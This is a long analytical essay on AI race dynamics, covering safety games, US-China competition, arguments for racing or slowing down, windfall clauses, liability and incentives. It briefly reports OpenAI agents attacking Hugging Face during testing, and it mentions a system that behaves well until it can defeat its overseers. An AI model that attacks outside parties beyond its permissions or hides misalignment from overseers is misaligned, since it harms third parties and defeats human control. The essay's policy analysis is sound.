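Researchers can vary the conditions of an experimental game to see how choices change, which they cannot do with a company's past decisions, but the players are not companies. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, people were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one.

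The game's payoffs help to explain why. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, set them out in full. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Each round also brings some income:

| | Opponent is safe | Opponent is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Player is unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth onwards, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average length is nine rounds. The player who is ahead at the end receives a prize of 100, and tied players share it. A winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, with a probability equal to the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe. A loser faces no setback and keeps its income.

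These are a player's expected payoffs in a nine-round race if each side makes the same choice throughout:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10%, a player does better by being unsafe, whatever the opponent does. At 60% and 90%, a player does better by matching the opponent, as in an assurance game. At 90%, though, being unsafe against an unsafe opponent is barely better than being safe.

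Players can also choose to cut corners only occasionally. Against an opponent who is always safe, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, one unsafe round in nine brings only a 10% chance of a setback, and the expected payoff is 99 instead of 59. Safety is therefore stable only if players respond to each other's unsafe choices.

An evolutionary model of the game reflects this. At 10% risk, the most common strategy is to always be unsafe. At 60%, it is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90%, it is to start safe and then copy. The human players did not show the expected difference between 60% and 90%, which suggests that a higher risk may restrain people less than the model predicts.

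In August 2026, Pham and colleagues repeated the game with seven language models and extended it to groups of three to five players. They first used 41 questions to check whether the models understood the game. Models that recited the rules well were sometimes poor at keeping track of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Giving the models correct arithmetic or changing the form of their answers could affect their later choices, even though the rules stayed the same.

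The models had no common strategy. Two models could be unsafe equally often but respond differently to their opponents or to falling behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, whereas the theory by Han and colleagues predicts less safety in larger groups. Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory and limited to the models and prompts they tested.

Neither experiment includes a shared catastrophe. A setback costs the winner its earnings and harms nobody else, so the games test how competition affects the risks people take with their own earnings. People might take more care if a mistake could kill everyone, or less if they thought an opponent would cause the disaster anyway. The studies are also weak evidence about companies, which have lawyers, regulators and months to make a decision.

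### Are the United States and China racing to superintelligence?

American officials often talk as if a race were under way. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues also cite the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and the president's statement that America is leading China and will continue to. Removing rules at home and restricting exports to a rival both fit Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's description of a racing state.

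But they define racing by its motive, the wish to reach AGI first. Governments have other reasons for these policies, and may want to grow their economies, build better weapons, or keep advanced chips from a rival's army. The commission's proposal shows that a race to AGI has some official support, but it doesn't show that the government adopted one.

Since September 2026, the White House has used "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the term's appearance in an official document does not show that the government is trying to build AI far more capable than humans. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside safety evaluators. He also welcomes a White House agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. These steps suggest that the government does not resist every restraint, though a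 state can race and cooperate at the same time.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on the risks of race rhetoric, argues that the present race is partly rhetoric. Companies have a reason to encourage talk of a race, since it helps them argue against regulation. For example, Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Meta would benefit from faster American innovation and might face less competition if foreign rivals slowed down.

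Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". This is a judgement about a government's intentions, and the evidence could change quickly. They point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Outsiders might therefore miss a secret programme, or mistake ordinary commercial development for one.

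Public evidence is stronger for a race between American companies than for a race between the American and Chinese governments to build superintelligence. Chinese companies can compete hard for customers without their government seeking world dominance through AI. If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, the United States still has a chance to avoid provoking a race that neither country can be sure of surviving.

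## Deciding whether to win the race or slow it

Someone can accept that advanced AI might end humanity and still want their own side to build it first. If somebody is going to build it anyway, the world may be safer with a careful developer ahead of a reckless one, and freer with a democracy ahead of a dictatorship. This is the strongest objection to mitigating AI races, because it makes the danger of the technology a reason to hurry.

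### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his online series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let a country find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

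Aschenbrenner doesn't expect a treaty to prevent this. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a side that cheated by building a few more would have gained little. If both had agreed to keep none, the first to cheat could have dominated the other. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be unstable in the same way, because a head start of a few months might be enough to win.

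Safety is also part of his case. With a two-month lead, the United States would have no time to stop and fix a problem, but with a two-year lead it could "cash in" part of that time, for example by delaying six months at a critical moment. Once its victory was certain, it could offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the benefits of AI if China accepted rules on safety and the spread of weapons.

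Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to AGI.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei holds a more cautious version of the view. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, he gave two reasons for staying ahead of authoritarian countries. He doubted they would use powerful AI well, and he thought a close contest would push everyone to race. He added that trying to stay ahead while guarding against the dangers of one's own systems might be futile. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that not building the technology could hand it to authoritarian powers, but building it too fast is reckless. He now wants companies to slow down without giving up the American lead.

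### Permanent domination as an existential catastrophe

A dictatorship that ruled the whole world forever would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, even if nobody died. No past dictatorship has been permanent, because soldiers can mutiny, citizens can revolt and foreign armies can invade. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence would remove these threats. Robots that obey every order could replace soldiers and police officers, and AI systems could check each citizen for disloyalty. If the regime also had a decisive advantage over every other country, nobody outside could overthrow it either.

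Supporters and opponents of racing both appeal to existential risk. Supporters fear that a tyrant will win, while opponents fear that the winner will rush and lose control of its AI.

A victory by an authoritarian state would not always be an existential catastrophe, though. As *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* points out, calling a government "authoritarian" describes how it treats its own people, not whether it would threaten anyone else. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know the Chinese government's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone, but he thinks the history of similar dictatorships makes this too risky to rely on.

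A democracy's victory could also end in tyranny. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that a country's decisive advantage over its rivals would belong in practice to whoever controlled the AI, perhaps one company or one part of the security services. That group would have the same advantage over its fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier. One safeguard would be AI that refuses unconstitutional orders, as soldiers should refuse illegal ones. But designing such safeguards takes time and public debate, and a race encourages haste and secrecy.

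Amodei shares some of this concern. In January 2026 he wrote that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. That principle protects people only if somebody can enforce it against those who control the AI. Slowing down could create the same danger, because a world authority strong enough to stop everyone from building AI might also be impossible to remove.

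### How bad would a rival's victory be?

An invented example shows how these fears can be weighed against each other. Suppose one side has a 60% chance of winning if it takes its time and an 80% chance if it races. Racing also raises the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 20%, whoever wins. Count a catastrophe as 0, the side's own safe win as 1 and a rival's safe win as v. If v is 0, a rival's safe win is as bad as a catastrophe, and if v is 1, the side doesn't care who wins. (In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, v is 1 minus enmity.) The expected payoffs are:

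Race: 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2v) = 0.64 + 0.16v

Slow down: 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4v) = 0.54 + 0.36v

The side should race only if v is below 0.5, meaning it thinks a rival's safe win would be worth less than half as much as its own.

People disagree widely about v. Katzke and Futerman report that when physicists discussed whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". He therefore put v well above 0 even with Nazi Germany as the rival. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", taken literally, implies that v is below 0.

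The threshold also depends on the other numbers. Each row of this table changes one of them and keeps the rest.

| Change to the example | Racing pays only if v is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Racing raises the risk only to 15% | 0.74 |
| Racing raises the risk to 30% | 0.09 |
| Racing raises the chance of winning only to 70% | 0.17 |
| Racing raises the chance of winning to 95% | 0.69 |
| Slowing down leaves only a 40% chance of winning | 0.74 |

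If racing raises the risk above 32.5%, the side is less likely to win safely by racing than by slowing down. Racing then makes sense only for a side that considers a rival's safe win worse than extinction.

The risk of tyranny at home also lowers the threshold. Suppose a hurried, secret project has a 10% chance of ending in a domestic dictatorship as bad as a catastrophe, even if the AI stays under control, and a slower, more open project would avoid this risk. The threshold then falls from 0.5 to 0.18.

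Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state would race despite a serious danger. In it, the United States would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it built one. If it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, and the United States regards Chinese domination as no better than losing control. Building therefore halves the chance of the worst outcome, so a government that cares only about its survival will build.

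This result depends on setting v at 0. Suppose that China's system would also have a 90% chance of staying under control and that the United States would be content if nobody built superintelligence. Holding back is then better if v is above about 0.56.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect the race for it to be extremely dangerous.

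One reason is the risk of war. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might attack before the project was finished, using cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman can think of only three ways to race without a serious risk of this:

- The rival does not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it has no reason to race, and the United States has much less reason to race against it.
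- The United States hides how close it is to success. But the project's energy use, supply chains and buildings would be hard to conceal.
- The rival expects to win. But then the race must be very close, so neither side has time to spare for safety.

Theft makes the problem worse, because the project can keep its lead only if it prevents rivals from stealing its research, and preventing theft gives them more reason to attack the project.

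Rendall and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if the other side's AI were clearly in the middle of an intelligence explosion, with each system rapidly building a better one.

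War could also begin without a deliberate plan to stop a rival's project. AI weapons may leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that is falling behind might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch. Because AI is hard to measure, two countries might each go to war expecting to win.

In the worked example, even a small chance of a war as bad as the catastrophe would matter. If racing added a 5% chance of such a war, bringing the total risk to 25%, the threshold for v would drop from 0.5 to 0.29. Most wars would be less destructive than the catastrophe and would lower the threshold by less.

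The other reason is that the winner might not be able to control its AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities improved very suddenly, since other states could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. But sudden progress would leave researchers little time to discover whether methods that controlled a weaker system still worked on a stronger one. If those methods failed, a system capable of defeating the world's armies could also defeat the army of the country that built it.

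This is the most convincing part of the case for slowing the race. The numbers in the worked example depend on each other, so someone who sets v close to 0 because they expect the winner to dominate everyone should also assume a higher risk of losing control. That risk could still be low in absolute terms, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on whether it is. A government that trusts its engineers to keep control could accept the argument and still race.

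Katzke and Futerman's illustrative assurance game gives each state 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing, and 0 for holding back while the other races. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be more than 50%. How much trust a state needs therefore depends on how much better it thinks mutual restraint would be, which is the point in dispute.

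### How much would the winner gain?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the race would bring domination. Progress may be more continuous than supporters of racing tend to imagine, with no threshold at which AI suddenly defeats everything weaker. If AI systems were ranked by capability, one at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The winner would then need a very large lead to dominate its rivals.

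Large leads are hard to keep because a rival can steal a model or train its own on the leading model's answers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that AI companies' security was generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means a company can stop the most determined attacks by powerful states. An intelligence explosion could still produce a large lead, but it would also raise the chance that no human controlled the result.

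In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises a related objection to Amodei. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

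If the winner could not dominate the loser, coming second would be much less frightening, so v would be higher and racing harder to justify. The dangers that *The Manhattan Trap* describes would also shrink, because rivals would have less reason to attack. Supporters of racing therefore face a difficulty, because the same prospect of total domination that makes losing so frightening also makes the race very dangerous. Their best answer is that an advantage might be large enough to let a rival bully other countries, but not large or obvious enough for anyone to start a war to prevent it.

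### Does racing make the rival race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent their doubts about domination by changing the payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma. Racing against a restrained rival is now worth 3 instead of 4, the same as mutual restraint. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing against a racing rival is still worth 1, while holding back is worth 0, so a government that treated its rival's behaviour as fixed would lose nothing by racing and might gain.

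The argument therefore depends on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's other point, that racing provokes the rival to race by convincing it that it will otherwise be dominated. Suppose the rival has a 40% chance of racing if the government holds back. With these payoffs, holding back is better if racing would raise that chance above 60%. The 60% is only illustrative, because only the order of the payoffs matters. They also expect cooperation to bring benefits of its own, which would make mutual restraint more attractive.

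Provocation has a large effect in the worked example too. Suppose the rival would normally take its time but might join a race if the first side starts one. If it joins, the first side's chance of winning returns to 60%, and the risk of catastrophe rises to 25%. If the chance of the rival joining is one in four, racing is the better choice only if v is below 0.32. If that chance is above about 53%, racing is the worse choice even when v is 0.

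The answer changes if the rival is certain to race. If slowing down alone gave a government a 40% chance of winning and left a 20% risk of catastrophe, racing would be the better choice whenever v was below 0.72. A government that puts v at 0.6 should therefore race if its rival is certain to, but slow down if its rival would do the same. For such a government, the evidence that China is not yet racing to superintelligence could determine whether it should race.

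A country that provokes a race might also lose it, which Rendall and colleagues count as a danger alongside war and loss of control. Aschenbrenner himself gave reasons to worry about this in 2024, writing that China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity over the previous decade as the United States has in total, and that it could steal American algorithms. If China would be such a formidable competitor once it "wakes up" to AGI, the United States has a strong reason not to wake it. He replies that dramatic progress in AI will wake China anyway. That is plausible, but China could notice that the technology is powerful without concluding that the United States intends to use it for domination.

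### Building a lead and spending it on safety

A country could try to combine both approaches by moving quickly while AI is relatively harmless and slowing down before it becomes dangerous. Its lead would give it time for safety work without letting a rival win. Models by Gan and by Roussel and colleagues also suggest that a strong leader can greatly reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

Slowing down now rather than earlier could make sense if safety researchers learn more from advanced models. Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about the dangers of powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of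 capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Suppose this plan gives a side a 70% chance of winning and a 12% risk of catastrophe. Its value is 0.88 × (0.7 + 0.3v), or 0.616 + 0.264v. If v is between about 0.23 and 0.79, that is better than both racing throughout and slowing down from the start, because the plan gives up only part of the lead and avoids most of the added danger.

These figures assume that the leader keeps its promise to slow down. If v is 0.6, the plan is worth 0.774, slowing down from the start is worth 0.756, and racing to the end is worth 0.736. If the leader might race to the end instead, the plan is better than slowing down from the start only if the chance of keeping the promise is above 52%.

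**A long enough lead.** Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models several months or more behind America's, so the six-month delay that Aschenbrenner mentions could use up the whole lead. But there may be more time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting a one- or two-year gap while catching up in chipmaking. In a 2026 paper, Anthropic described the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial. That lead may be safer than a lead in models, which thieves can copy.

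The leader also has to know how far ahead it is. It may lose the race by pausing if it overestimates its lead, or rush unnecessarily if it underestimates it.

An American company that is a year ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American company, and would lose its place if it paused alone. A country can therefore use its lead to slow down only if all its leading developers slow down together.

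Much safety research consists of tests that show when a system has become too dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that such tests are of little use to a developer that can't stop when its system fails one. They argue that racing weakens the ability to stop or steer development, which they call "capability restraint", a term borrowed from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Racing also gives researchers less time to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

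OpenAI's pause in August 2026 shows that a leading company can stop some of its work, but OpenAI paused only after its agents had attacked another company. A company that plans to use its lead to slow down would have to stop before a disaster, possibly based on ambiguous test results.

A government that raced because it feared its rival will probably still fear that rival when the time comes to slow down, so it may not want to stop. Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner for assuming that the United States would make safety an important goal. They note that the Trump administration has announced it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human aims. A promise to slow down later is more believable if someone other than the leader can enforce it.

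**A rival that accepts the outcome.** Under Aschenbrenner's deal, China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from the United States, which would soon be strong enough to break it. China's last good opportunity to attack would come before the United States gained that strength. American statements may make the promise harder to believe. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's 2024 hope that democracies would achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. China would have more reason to expect fair treatment if the offer came earlier, while China could still compete.

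A leader can also use its extra time to do safety research and share the results. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues likewise recommend sharing methods for keeping AI under control, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Some of these methods might also help the rival build more powerful systems. But if the leader can share methods that don't, it makes a catastrophe less likely even if it loses the race.

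## Changing what developers stand to gain and lose

A developer that won't be the only one to slow down may still take more care if it gains less from winning or loses more by being careless. Measures that change these incentives leave companies and states free to compete.

### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause is a binding promise by a developer to share extreme profits from advanced AI. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that companies sign before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits. The promise would work like an income tax, with rates that depend on how large the profits are compared with the world economy:

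| Profits as a share of world output | Share of that slice donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, about 1.9% of projected world output. It would donate $488 billion, just under a tenth of that profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a windfall clause mainly to protect people from unemployment and inequality. Bova and colleagues added one to the 2016 race model of Armstrong and colleagues and found that it could also make a race safer. In that model, enmity (e) is how much a team minds a rival's safe win. When two teams know each other's capabilities, which are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average risk of disaster is e − e²/3. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 therefore cuts the risk from about 67% to 42%.

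A windfall clause acts like a reduction in enmity, because the winner keeps less and the loser also values some of what the winner gives away. If the winner pledges a share τ of the prize, the teams behave as if their enmity were:

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

Here d measures how much a team dislikes seeing the money donated, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The table applies the formula to two bitter rivals (e = 1) with d = 0.4.

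| Share of prize pledged | Average risk of disaster | Each team's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 0.17 |
| 10% | 64% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 49% | 0.28 |
| 80% | 27% | 0.43 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.60 |

The donation rates that O'Keefe and colleagues suggested would do little to reduce the risk here. A company that donated a tenth of its prize would barely change the risk, and since the top rate is 50%, no company would donate more than half.

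Larger pledges benefit the teams themselves, because a smaller prize they are more likely to collect is worth more than a large one they will probably never collect. Even a team that knows it is ahead can gain. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, competition limits the leader to a safety level of 0.2, so its expected payoff is also 0.2. If it pledged 87% of the prize, the follower would have so little to gain by overtaking that the leader could take every precaution, and its expected payoff would rise to 0.65.

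If a team without precautions had only a 10% chance of causing a disaster, though, the leader could expect at least 0.9 without a clause and would refuse to pledge more than a quarter of the prize. A strong clause therefore appeals to a company only if it believes the race is very dangerous.

David Tan considers giving part of the prize directly to the rival in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. His aim is to close the suicide region, the range in which a country deploys AGI at an expected loss to stop its rival from going first. The loser's share has to be at least:

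(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

In the earlier example, the investment (I) costs 10, the AGI has an 80% chance (π) of being safe, and a catastrophe causes each country a loss of 100 (D). The required share is 20/50, or 40%. With that share, neither country would rush to deploy until AGI was worth 62.5, the social planner's threshold, instead of 12.5. A 20% share would raise the figure from 12.5 to only about 21, which is much less than half of the increase that the full 40% would bring. As the loss from a catastrophe grows, the required share approaches one half.

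Tan suggests sharing the prize through a windfall clause, but under such a clause the winner gives money to good causes, not to the rival. Each dollar paid to the rival narrows the gap between winning and losing by two dollars, because the winner loses a dollar and the loser gains one. If both sides value a donation equally, each dollar donated narrows the gap by only one dollar, so the winner would have to donate 80% of the prize to narrow it as much as by paying the rival 40%.

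*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (March 2026) still described the windfall clause as a proposal. The closest precedent was OpenAI's former cap on investors' returns, which sent any excess to its non-profit parent. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and its non-profit foundation now controls a for-profit company. The campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) objects that almost the same people sit on the boards of both.

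Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (2026). This may weaken their personal motive to win, but it doesn't commit other shareholders. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has also suggested policies for spreading AI revenue if unemployment reached unprecedented levels, including equity-sharing and sovereign wealth funds. These suggestions do not bind the company.

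**Getting companies to sign and pay.** A company that signs alone gives up profits while its rivals race as before. Bova and colleagues would solve this with a contract that takes effect only once every competitor has signed. They also find that companies would rarely want to withdraw during the race. The temptation is greater afterward, when the winner has already benefited from safer competition and only has to pay. By then it might also be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

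Delay makes signing more expensive. In 2019, O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that for a company with a 1% chance of making windfall profits by 2060, the expected cost of signing was about $650 million in present value. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They argued that American law would allow directors to accept such a cost, just as it allows them to grant share options that may one day be worth billions. With a 20% chance, the same calculation gives a cost of $13 billion, which shareholders would find harder to overlook.

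### Joining the leader

A developer that is losing could help the leader instead of trying to overtake it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

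A promise by the runner-up to join the leader would remove the rival most likely to make the leader hurry. In the 2016 model with five teams and maximum enmity, the average risk of disaster is 83%. If the top two teams merged, the average gap between the leader and its nearest rival would double and the risk would fall to 67%, even if the merged team were no more capable than the leader had been. If there were only two teams, the merger would end the race and the leader could take every precaution.

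OpenAI's present commitment is unclear. The charter was still on its website in late June 2026, but Altman (2026) doesn't repeat the promise in *Our principles*, published that April. He says only that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, read the new document as a sign that the company would no longer step aside.

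The promise was always easy to avoid, because OpenAI would decide whether a competitor shared its values and was close enough to success. A company that thinks it is level with its rival can also conclude that there is no leader to join. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, attributes the race-like competition between OpenAI and Anthropic to a deep split between them, so each may be especially reluctant to decide that the other deserves its help. A promise that named an outside judge and a measurable trigger would be harder to avoid.

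### Making developers pay for harm

Liability makes a developer pay for the damage it causes. Tan imagines a regulator that charges whoever deploys an unsafe AGI. In a catastrophe, the deployer and its rival each suffer a loss of D. The cancellation effect removes the deployer's own loss from its decision to go first, so Tan sets the charge at 2D to make up for both losses rather than only the rival's.

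In the example, a liability of 200 raises the value at which a country would rush to deploy from 12.5 to 62.5. A liability of 50 raises it to 25, so a smaller liability still helps.

Nobody can collect damages after extinction, and a developer that expects to die in the catastrophe has no reason to fear a lawsuit. The damages would also be too large to pay. If each of 8.2 billion lives is valued at $10 million, the figure American agencies use, extinction would cost $82,000 trillion, or more than 16,000 years of profits for the company in the windfall example. Tan accepts that no company or state could put up 2D.

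**Penalties before deployment.** Tan proposes making developers deposit money before they deploy. An independent custodian could hold the money, or the developer could issue a catastrophe bond, which sets money aside and releases it if a defined event occurs. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose the deposit, even if nothing went wrong.

A guaranteed penalty can have the same effect as a much larger one that depends on a disaster. Tan's figure of 2D assumes that the developer pays only if the AGI is unsafe, which has a 20% chance in the example. A guaranteed penalty of 40 would have the same effect as a 20% chance of paying 200. For a 1% risk of extinction, however, the equivalent guaranteed penalty would be about $820 trillion for the world as a whole, so any realistic deposit would weaken the incentive to rush but not remove it.

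A penalty for uncertified deployment would not have applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because the attack happened during testing. A rule meant to prevent loss of control would have to cover testing and internal use as well as deployment, and it would need tests good enough to justify a certificate.

**Damages for near misses.** The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages when an AI system causes a survivable accident that could have been far worse. The developer would then pay for the risk it took, which no court could make it do after an extinction. If the same carelessness is 100 times as likely to cause a survivable accident as to kill everyone, the damages for each accident would again have to be $820 trillion, a hundredth of the cost of extinction. In practice, bankruptcy limits the penalty to what the company owns. Losing a company worth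 a trillion dollars would still be a strong deterrent, except for a company that expects to fail anyway if it loses the race. Large penalties would also give developers a reason to hide their accidents.

A government could require developers to buy insurance before they build or deploy a powerful system. Developers would then have to pay now for a distant risk, and insurers would have a reason to inspect them and charge careless ones more. But an insurer wouldn't pay claims after extinction, so it has no commercial reason to include that risk in the premium.

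Insurance and near-miss damages reduce existential risk only if the precautions that prevent accidents humanity would survive also prevent existential catastrophes. Tan expects this to be largely true, since both can come from the same failure to align a system with human goals. This is plausible for basic monitoring and security, but less convincing for a system that behaves well until it is capable enough to defeat its overseers, because no smaller accident would come first.

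Tan's bonds and deposits are still proposals. In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

### Rewarding care and punishing carelessness

Other incentives apply to everyday safety practice, long before anyone is close to AGI. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues add punishments and rewards to their model of a race between safe and unsafe teams. As before, unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. In a short race, intervention is useful only if the probability of a setback is between 33% and 78%.

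A safe team can punish an unsafe rival by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. This slows the rival, but it also takes effort and slows the punisher. The table shows how high the risk must be for punishers to do better than unsafe teams when punishment slows both teams by the same amount. A safe team's normal speed is 1.

| Speed that each side loses | Punishers do better if the probability of a setback is above |
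|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 1.0 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 33% |

In a short race, the unsafe team's only advantage is its speed, so punishment can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the offender. A punishment that stops both teams solves the problem across the whole range.

In this model, punishment can be harmful when it slows the punisher a little and its rival a lot. Suppose it slows the punisher by 0.1 and the rival by 1.0. The punisher then moves at 0.9 and the unsafe team at 0.5, so the punisher wins the race. Safe behaviour can then spread even where the risk is low and faster development would have left everyone better off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

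A safe team can reward another by sharing knowledge or staff, which speeds up the recipient and slows down the giver. This discourages unsafe behaviour only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. Teams also have a reason to accept rewards without giving any, so few keep giving them. Punishment usually reduces unsafe behaviour more than rewards do, but unlike rewards it can suppress useful risk-taking. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishments when the danger is clearly high, as with new aircraft.

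That advice fits existential risk poorly, because a setback in the model harms only the careless team. Suppose each setback also caused outsiders harm equal to nine times the value of the prize. Unsafe development would then be better overall only if the probability of a setback were below about 3%, instead of 33%. If the harm were 99 times the prize, the limit would be about 0.3%. When a mistake could kill everyone, uncertainty about the risk is a reason to punish carelessness early. Rewarding safe developers with extra speed could also backfire if safety research needs more time.

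*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes a different way to avoid over-regulation. Teams choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, and only those that sign and then break it face sanctions. In the paper's model, this improves the outcome in every kind of short race. Anthropic was able to end its pause pledge by rewriting its own policy, which illustrates why the sanctions matter.

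Bad publicity can also penalize developers by driving away users. In simulations from *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), press coverage can lead developers to make safe products, but it fails if the information is unreliable or safety costs too much. Journalists would also struggle to report on systems that a company uses only internally.

Fines fail if a company can treat them as a running cost. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), a model of the drug industry, suggests that AI companies might do this if safety testing became too burdensome. It recommends rewards that don't require public money, such as faster regulatory review for companies that comply. In that model, it takes a somewhat larger incentive to restore good practice after an industry has almost abandoned it than to maintain it, which favours acting early.

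### When the prize is dominance

Financial incentives work best on developers that are racing for money. In a longer report on the windfall clause, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) allow for a nation to sign one but concentrate on private companies. Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can divide the prize and pay it out. A share of a rival's profits would do little to reassure a state that fears domination by that rival.

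In Tan's example, suppose AGI is worth 30 to the winner, of which 6 is money and 24 is power over the loser. Even if the winner handed over all the money, the loser would get only 20% of the prize. Each country would still rush to deploy, because with that split it would do so whenever AGI was worth more than about 21. To prevent the rush, the loser's share would have to exceed 29%, so the winner would have to give up some of the power too.

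Liability has the same weakness. Tan concedes that a developer might gladly forfeit its deposit for total dominance. A government can instead threaten to take away something the developer needs to win, such as its computing power or its permission to train new models. This could restrain a company that would ignore a fine, but a government that wants its national champion to win may not enforce its own rules.

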